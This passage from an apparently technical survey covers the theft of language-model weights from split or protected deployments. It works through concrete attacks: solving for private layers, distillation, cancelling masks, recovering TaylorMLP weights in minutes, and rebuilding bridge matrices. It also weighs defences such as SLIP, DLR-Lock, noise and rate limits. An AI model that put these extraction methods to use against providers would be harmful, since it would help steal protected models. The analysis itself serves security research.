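compared with about 7 million for a layer of GPT-2 Small. The requirement now grows with the number of weights instead of the width, so size gives the provider much more protection against exact recovery. It gives less protection against a replica that is merely useful. The attacks on Llama2-70B's top layers used at most 26 million tokens of text and still recovered most of its benchmark performance.

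### Training, computing and error growth

An attacker may have enough equations and still be unable to solve them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory can't quantify the limits of extraction under different constraints. For now, only experiments can show how the difficulty grows.

The best exact attack on a transformer block needs far more queries than the minimum. At a width of 256, Zheng and colleagues used between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight. Each query returned 256 numbers, so they collected 67 to 120 numbers for every unknown weight. At the same rate, one layer of Llama2-70B would take 220 to 400 million queries, thousands of times the minimum of 104,000 estimated by counting unknowns. That range is probably too high, because they needed fewer queries per weight as the blocks got larger.

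Distillation may instead fail because gradient descent doesn't find a good solution, even with plenty of equations, as SEM's results on bottom layers suggest. A larger private layer has more weights to adjust, and settings that work for one size may be wrong for another.

The memory an attacker needs depends on how many layers the attack trains. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser, so training every layer takes about 6 GB for OPT-350M and over 1 TB for Llama2-70B. If the attacker trains only one private layer on recorded hidden states, as in SEM, the memory needed depends mostly on the size of that layer. Even the 70-billion-parameter model then takes only about 14 GB, which fits on a single graphics card.

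Errors could still make a large model harder to copy because they can build up over more layers. Suppose every layer increased the relative error in the hidden states by 5%. An error in the first layer would grow 1.7-fold by the end of a 12-layer model and 47-fold by the end of an 80-layer one. The 0.8% error that Zheng and colleagues reached against a block running in BF16 would become 1.4% and 38%, respectively. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate across models of different sizes.

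Wider models may be easier to steal from because each query reveals more, but they also have more unknowns to recover. Folkerts and Tsoutsos expect wider models to be more exposed, because GPT-2's hidden states grow from 768 numbers in the smallest version to 1,600 in the largest. However, one token supplies about 1/9,200 of the equations an attacker needs to recover a full layer of GPT-2 Small, and about 1/104,000 of those needed for a full layer of Llama2-70B.

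The idea that depth protects a model is also untested. Huang and colleagues' theorem compares locations within a single, infinitely deep model, so they don't claim that deeper models are safer. Large models are usually both wider and deeper than small ones, so comparing them can't separate the effects of width and depth.

### Studies that vary size

Two 2026 studies partly address this question. Zheng and colleagues kept the relative error below 1% for synthetic blocks of five sizes, but a single block has no layers above it where an error could grow.

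*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* attacks models with up to 405 billion parameters, but in a design that gives out the weights in a secret order. The TEE hides this order by adding masks, which are all mixtures of the same ten vectors. The attacker first sends zeros, so that only masks come back, and works out how to cancel them. The attacker then sends vectors with a single 1 to find where each position goes.

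| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,346 | 6 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,682 | 25 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,258 | 101 minutes |

The number of queries is the width of the masked vector plus ten, and the time grows with roughly the square of the width. At this rate, recovering the order for all 126 layers of the largest model would take about nine days on a single processor thread. These timings, which come from a simulation of the protection scheme, show that size is a weak defence once a design has an algebraic flaw, but they don't show whether size protects layers that the provider never hands out.

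The evidence has a larger gap for attacks that start from a published model related to the target. Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on no model larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### An experiment to separate width from depth

Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, would suit a better test. EleutherAI trained all the sizes on the same text in the same order, and some of them share a width or a depth. A researcher could withhold one eighth of the layers, which divides each of these five models into eight equal locations:

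| Model | Layers | Width | Private layers | Private weights | Tokens for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 3 | 38 million | 1.8 million |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 2 | 101 million | 2.5 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 3 | 151 million | 3.7 million |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 4 | 315 million | 6.1 million |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 4 | 805 million | 9.8 million |

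In the last column, the attacker has 50 times the minimum number of tokens at every size. Comparing the 1B and 1.4B models, which have equal widths, would show the effect of depth. If error growth protects deep models, the bottom layers of the 1.4B model should be harder to replace than those of the 1B model. Comparing 410M with 1.4B, or 2.8B with 6.9B, would show the effect of width. Repeating the attacks with the same number of tokens for every model would test whether wider models leak more per query.

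Libon and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions about an attacker, and the most important one here is the interface. The researcher should run the attacks once with hidden states returned and once with only text, and tune the learning rate separately for each model size. Prediction loss on new text would be a better measure of success than benchmark scores, since the smallest models would score near chance on many benchmarks.

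A researcher could measure error growth with less compute by not running an attack. The test would add random errors of a fixed relative size to the original model's hidden states at each split location and record how much the predictions get worse. If the bottom layers of the deeper models tolerate these errors well but the attacks on them still fail, the obstacle is training rather than error growth.

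With three random seeds and five passes through the data, the main set of text-based attacks would take roughly twice as much computing as Huang and colleagues needed for one such attack on Llama2-70B. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so we would still need a few runs on a family with larger models to check whether any trend continues.

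## Defences that change what the public part reveals

A provider can change the weights it releases, or the hidden states that pass between the public and private parts, instead of withholding more layers. A provider with a server can also restrict the server's answers.

### Splitting a matrix by its singular values

SLIP, a design from Microsoft, splits individual weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a sum of components:

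W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component picks out one direction in the input (v), scales it by a singular value (σ) and sends it in one direction in the output (u). The provider keeps the k components with the largest singular values and gives the user the sum of the rest. For example,

[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1].

The first matrix on the right has the singular value 4 and the second has 2, so the provider would keep the first.

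In tests on Llama2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, *SLIP* found that removing fewer than ten components from certain matrices in a single layer raised perplexity from around 10 into the thousands.

Keeping only one component private isn't safe. In the example, the exposed matrix turns the input (1, 1) into zero, so the private component must act on that direction, and the same reasoning gives its output direction. The private component therefore has the form c[1, 1; 1, 1], and one input-output pair for the whole matrix is enough to find that c is 2. SLIP describes this attack and requires at least two private components, but suggests about 50 in practice.

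An exposed square matrix still leaks information when k, the number of missing components, is larger. The inputs that the matrix turns into zero reveal the space spanned by the missing components' input directions, and its transpose reveals the same for the output directions. Only a k × k table connecting the two spaces remains unknown. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix lacks 50 components, the table has 2,500 entries, while the components written out in full have 409,600. The attacker can find k by counting the singular values that are nearly zero. Liu and colleagues similarly estimated the number of mask directions in ArrowCloak from the ratios between neighbouring singular values.

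Rounding would make these directions less precise, and the shortcut saves less on rectangular feed-forward matrices. But if a provider split every matrix in ten layers of Llama2-7B this way, the attacker would have to find about 10.5 million numbers instead of 2 billion weights.

### Masking what passes between the sides

Like TEESlice, SLIP masks hidden states so that an attacker can't solve for a matrix from its inputs and outputs. It splits the matrix into a private part W_C and an exposed part W_D. The server adds a random mask r to the hidden state a, sends out the sum and gets back W_D(a + r). It then subtracts W_D r, adds W_C a and applies the activation function.

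With the matrices above, if a = (2, 1) and r = (5, 7), the user's machine receives a + r = (7, 8) and returns (−1, 1). Subtracting W_D r, which is (−2, 2), leaves (1, −1). Adding the private part's contribution of (6, 6) gives (7, 5), the same result as applying the whole matrix to a. The real protocol uses whole numbers modulo a large prime and a fresh mask each time, so a + r is equally likely to be any vector and reveals nothing about a.

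### What SLIP's security proof covers

*SLIP-SEC* gives the fullest security proof. The proof applies to a network of weight matrices, each followed by an activation function, in which the provider splits every matrix. It assumes that the attacker follows the protocol on the user's machine but may study everything the machine receives. Because the masked vectors look uniformly random, the attacker could have generated equally useful ones without the provider, and so learns nothing from the messages beyond the model's final answer.

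A second version of the protocol detects wrong results from a user's machine, which the user might send to see how an error changes the answer. The server multiplies each result by secret random vectors and compares the product with a value it can predict. With L matrices, c secret vectors and arithmetic modulo p, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most L/pᶜ. For 224 matrices, two secret vectors and a prime near 2³¹, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁶.

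Both proofs assume, but don't show, that the split is *safe*, meaning that an attacker who has the exposed weights and can query the model does hardly better than one who can only query it. SLIP's designers hypothesise that every large language model has such a split. Their definition requires only that both attackers finish in polynomial time. This ignores constant factors, so a split could count as safe even if the exposed weights made theft a thousand times faster. The proofs also don't cover attacks that copy the model from its ordinary answers, or side channels such as timing.

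Splitting only some of the matrices, as SLIP proposes, leaves another gap. Whenever an unsplit layer comes next, the server sends the hidden state unmasked. The attacker would then know the inputs and outputs of any split matrix with unsplit layers on both sides, and could solve for that matrix as if there were no masks. Splitting several layers in a row hides what passes between them, but the attacker still sees what enters and leaves the group. An attacker facing private middle layers usually sees this much, but here the attacker also knows most of the content of the private matrices.

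SLIP tests the split by fine-tuning the exposed part of Phi-2 with LoRA for ten passes over the Alpaca instructions. The exposed models started at chance level, and the versions that exposed 92% to 97.5% of the model resisted recovery. The test was fairly weak because the attack used none of the victim's answers and didn't exploit the directions that the exposed matrices map to zero.

SLIP's speed is also in doubt. Its designers estimated 222 milliseconds for a 32-token input, using a simplified Llama 2 with 70 of its 224 matrices split. The server would do only 1.5% of the calculations. But by their own formula the two sides exchange

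4,096 × 32 × 141 = 18.5 million numbers,

while their results list 1.85 million. At four bytes each and 25 MB a second, the transfer alone takes about three seconds. The estimate also doesn't seem to include a network delay for each of the 70 exchanges, which at 35 milliseconds apiece would add another 2.5 seconds. A TEE inside the user's machine would avoid most of this.

As with TEESlice, making each new mask also takes the provider as much work as running the exposed matrix. The speed estimate appears to rely on building each mask from 50 stored noise vectors, which avoids this work. The proofs don't cover such masks, and researchers have broken a design that mixed its masks from ten fixed vectors.

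### Publishing transformed weights

Some providers would rather publish the whole model in a form that people can run but not modify. In principle, cryptographers can do this by obfuscating the program, which hides how it works but still lets it run, but the process is far too slow to be practical. According to an estimate cited in *SLIP*, obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 takes 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6 GB program.

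TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, uses a much lighter transformation on the feed-forward networks. Suppose a neuron receives z, adds a private constant b, applies an activation function f and multiplies the result by a private weight w. TaylorMLP replaces this calculation with a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function near a chosen point z₀. The provider publishes z₀ and the coefficients

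θₙ = w f⁽ⁿ⁾(s) / n!, where s = z₀ + b

and f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of f. The user adds up θ₀ + θ₁(z − z₀) + θ₂(z − z₀)² and so on. The published files no longer contain w or b, and the model runs up to eight times more slowly, so the provider can still sell access to the fast version.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, objected that weight release schemes made only informal security claims. They defined security through games, as cryptographers do. In the weight-recovery game, the attacker receives the published weights and wins by producing weights close to the originals. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker wins with more than negligible probability. In the efficient-inference game, the attacker must produce the model's answer with less computation than the published version needs. In the indistinguishability game,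 the attacker sees two original models and one published version, and must tell which original the published version came from.

Resisting weight recovery is the weakest of these guarantees, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who rebuilt the model with its neurons in a different order would lose the game, although the copy would work perfectly. Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in either of the other two games also resists weight recovery. For efficient inference, the proof assumes that recovering the weights and then running the model takes less work than producing one slow answer. That is unrealistic for a single answer, but the attacker can spread the work of recovery over many answers.

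TaylorMLP fails even the weight-recovery game. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels w and leaves an equation in s alone:

θ₁ / (2θ₂) = f′(s) / f″(s).

For example, suppose f(x) = x³, w = 5 and s = 2. The published coefficients are then θ₁ = 60 and θ₂ = 30. The left side is 1 and the right side is s/2, so s = 2. Dividing θ₁ by f′(2) = 12 gives w = 5. Since z₀ is public, the attacker also learns b.

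Yang and colleagues ran the attack on a computer with 20 processor cores and no graphics card. They counted a weight as recovered if its error was below 1%.

| Model | Weights recovered | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 99.99% | 20 seconds | $0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 99.76% | 2 minutes | $0.05 |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.88% | 7 minutes | $0.17 |
| Llama2-7B | 100.00% | 5 minutes | $0.13 |
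| Llama2-13B | 100.00% | 10 minutes | $0.22 |

The few failures came from rounding, because the ratio of derivatives becomes unstable for unusual values of s. A provider could publish fewer coefficients, but this would make the model less accurate, and the attack needs only two usable coefficients.

### Changing the coordinates between participants

*Unextractable Protocol Models* considers a different thief, one of the people who pool their computers to run a model. Each computer holds one stage, a group of consecutive layers, so a participant could collect the stages one at a time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under another name. Long and colleagues try to prevent this with transforms that change over time.

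Suppose one stage ends with the matrix V and the next begins with U. For any invertible matrix T,

VU = (VT)(T⁻¹U).

The first participant replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The model's answers stay the same, but the hidden states between the stages are now in different coordinates. For example, let

T = [2, 1; 1, 1] and T⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 2].

If the original hidden state was (3, 1), the first stage now sends (3, 1)T = (7, 4). The second stage multiplies this by T⁻¹ to restore (3, 1).

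Later, the participants apply another transform, S = [1, 1; 0, 1], and the second stage now undoes S first and then T. A thief who copied the first stage before this change and the second stage after it would feed (7, 4) into the second stage and get (10, −13) instead of (3, 1). To make the two stages work together, the thief needs the product of all the transforms applied between the two copies, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

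The transforms are mostly random rotations and reflections, which don't magnify rounding errors. On Llama 3.2 1B, changing the transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to the traffic and 10% to the graphics memory used. During training, changing it every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time. Models in 16-bit arithmetic eventually became unusable unless each participant also kept a high-precision copy of the weights. The method also doesn't work with Adam, the most common family of optimisers, because Adam stores squared gradients that participants can't convert to the new coordinates.

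### Repairing stages that don't fit

Long and colleagues tested how much training an attacker would need to repair a model assembled from mismatched layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The assembled model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 took at least 80%.

Those figures apply to ordinary fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. An attacker could instead freeze the layers and train only the bridge matrices. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers and 15 joins between the layers, these matrices have about 63 million unknown entries, or roughly 5% of the model. Long and colleagues don't report such an attack.

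If identical inputs recur, the attacker doesn't need to train anything. Let X be the hidden states that some text produces at a join on one date, and X′ the hidden states that the same text produces there later. Then

X′ = XB,

where B is the bridge matrix. With at least 2,048 linearly independent hidden states, the attacker can solve for B directly, and the cost of repair falls almost to zero. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the system sends varied inputs to its machines at random. They also discuss an attacker who controls an earlier stage and feeds in the same invented hidden states on both dates. Other participants could catch this by comparing the hidden states with normal ones. But an attacker could also pose as a customer and submit the same ordinary text until it passed through the right machines on both dates. That would be much harder to recognise.

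Comparing two copies of the same stage may be easier still. Its last matrix is VT on the first date and VTS on the second. When the model is only answering questions, V doesn't change, so an attacker who has held the stage on both dates can solve for S. This weakens Long and colleagues' estimate of the risk, which assumes that the attacker must collect every stage within three consecutive changes. If an attacker controls a fraction p of the machines and the system keeps R copies of each of its S stages, they put the chance of success over T changes at about

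(T − 2)(3pR)ˢ, where the exponent s is the number of stages.

With p = 0.001, R = 10, 20 stages and a million changes, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. But an attacker who can link copies of the same stage only needs to hold both stages of each neighbouring pair at about the same time, and can collect different pairs on different dates. With the same numbers, the attacker would expect about 900 opportunities for each pair. Keeping each participant on one stage for a long time would reduce that number. Long and colleagues don't seem to consider this attack.

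They tested the system only on single machines and assume that most participants are honest. They also warn that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for safety or switch the model off. In a split deployment with one provider and one user, the method would add little protection, because the user already holds all the public layers.

### Publishing weights that are hard to fine-tune

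Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, publish the complete model but try to make it expensive to modify. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces each feed-forward network with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers that has roughly the same number of weights. Each thin layer computes

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢ f(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ)),

where U and V are thin matrices, α is a trained number, f is an activation function and norm rescales the hidden state. To run the model, a computer can discard each intermediate result as soon as it has calculated the next. To train it, the computer has to store those results or calculate them again, and a longer chain produces more of them.

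The provider first trains each chain to imitate the original network, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. On Qwen3-0.6B, this cost some accuracy:

| Test | Original | Locked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.3% | 36.8% |
| ARC-easy | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| ARC-challenge | 33.7% | 29.0% |
| HellaSwag | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| PIQA | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| BoolQ | 63.8% | 63.8% |

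Honest users also wait longer. With specially written code, the deepest version of Qwen3-8B took 1.22 times as long as the original to process prompts of 32,768 tokens, and 2.35 times as long with prompts of 1,024 tokens. Shorter chains reduce the delay but weaken the lock.

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and original versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text at four learning rates. The locked model never matched the original's best result, and at the highest rate its training collapsed. It took 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its own best result as the original took to match it. Allowing for the extra calculations, they estimate that fine-tuning the locked model takes at least 6.4 times as much compute. In unoptimised code, it took 109 times as many GPU-hours, which they treat as an upper bound. Freezing the chains or using LoRA didn't make fine-tuning efficient again.

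An attacker can also reverse the process by training ordinary feed-forward networks to imitate the chains, and then fine-tune the result as usual. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much training as locking the model did. Their settings for Qwen3-0.6B imply about 2 billion tokens for the first stage of locking and 0.8 billion for the second. The total is large for someone who wants one small adaptation, but it's less than 0.01% of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. One attacker could also unlock the model once and share it with everyone else.

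The provider's remaining advantage is its training data. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that efficient unlocking needs text similar to what the provider used to train or lock the model, which only the provider has. But they locked Qwen3 without Alibaba's training data, using a public collection of web text called Nemotron-CC, and most scores fell by only a few points. This suggests that an attacker might unlock a model about as well with public text. Secret data would probably matter more for a model with specialised skills that web text rarely covers.

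A provider could lock the public layers of a split model to hinder attacks that retrain them. That wouldn't stop SEM, which trains only the substitute, using recorded hidden states. It would also take away the main benefit of a split deployment for customers who want to fine-tune the public layers.

### Returning less and adding noise

A provider with its own server can limit what an attacker learns from each query. Few published studies measure how much worse this makes split models for honest users, so much of the effect has to be estimated.

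If the private layers are at the top, the server can return only the chosen token. Users then lose the probabilities, which they might need to judge the model's confidence. Hiding the probabilities made Carlini and colleagues' attack on the final matrix take about fifteen times as many queries but didn't stop it. Removing the option to bias tokens blocks that version of the attack but also prevents honest users from banning or favouring particular words. Such limits are harder to apply when the private layers are at the bottom or in the middle, because those layers have to return full hidden states.

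According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, companies that develop reasoning models usually hide the full text of a model's intermediate reasoning because it makes good training data for a copy. Attackers respond by asking the model to explain its steps, improve a proposed line of reasoning or justify a grade. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check an answer.

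Noise tends to hurt honest users more than attackers. If the server adds an independent random error of 1% to each number it returns, an attacker who averages 10,000 answers to the same query can reduce the error to about 0.01%. The server could prevent this by always using the same error for the same query, but errors on different queries would still largely cancel when the attacker fits one set of weights to all the answers. An honest user asks most questions once and gets the full error. In a split model, that error then passes through the remaining public layers and can change the next token, and therefore the rest of the reply.

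Rounding the model's numbers also adds noise. Zheng and colleagues' copies of transformer blocks were thousands of times less exact when the target ran in BF16 instead of 32-bit precision. Many models already run in BF16, so their users would lose nothing. Coarser rounding would protect more but could make the answers worse.

### Limiting and detecting queries

Rate limits work best against attacks that need very large numbers of queries. If each account could send 100,000 tokens a day, solving for one layer of Mistral 7B at the query rate of the best exact attack would take at least 570 days. The distillation attacks on Llama2-70B's top layers used at most 26 million tokens, which would take up to 260 days with one account or 26 days with ten. But the same limit would make the service useless to a hospital whose 500 employees each use 10,000 tokens a day, or 5 million in total. If the provider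 raised the limit to suit the hospital, one dishonest employee with access to the hospital's account could collect enough data for distillation in less than a week.

The provider could also look for suspicious queries. Attackers who solve for weights often send vectors that no text would produce. The server can compare incoming vectors with normal hidden states, or occasionally request the original text and run the public layers on it to check that the vectors match. Rerunning 1% of requests would take about 1% of the computation those layers normally need. But it would reveal some customers' text to the provider and produce false alarms for customers who had fine-tuned their layers. To avoid those false alarms, the provider would need the fine-tuned weights, which many customers would refuse to hand over.

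Distillation is harder to detect because its queries can be ordinary questions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every distillation method it describes also has legitimate uses, so even an accurate detector could flag many innocent people. Suppose a service has a million customers and 100 of them are thieves. A detector that catches 90% of thieves and flags 0.1% of honest customers would flag 90 thieves and about 1,000 honest customers. Closing all those accounts would mostly punish honest customers, while reviewing them by hand would cost money and might require reading private conversations.

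A TEE on the user's machine can enforce a query limit only if it has a clock or counter that the owner can't reset. If the TEE runs offline, the provider can't compare accounts or close them.
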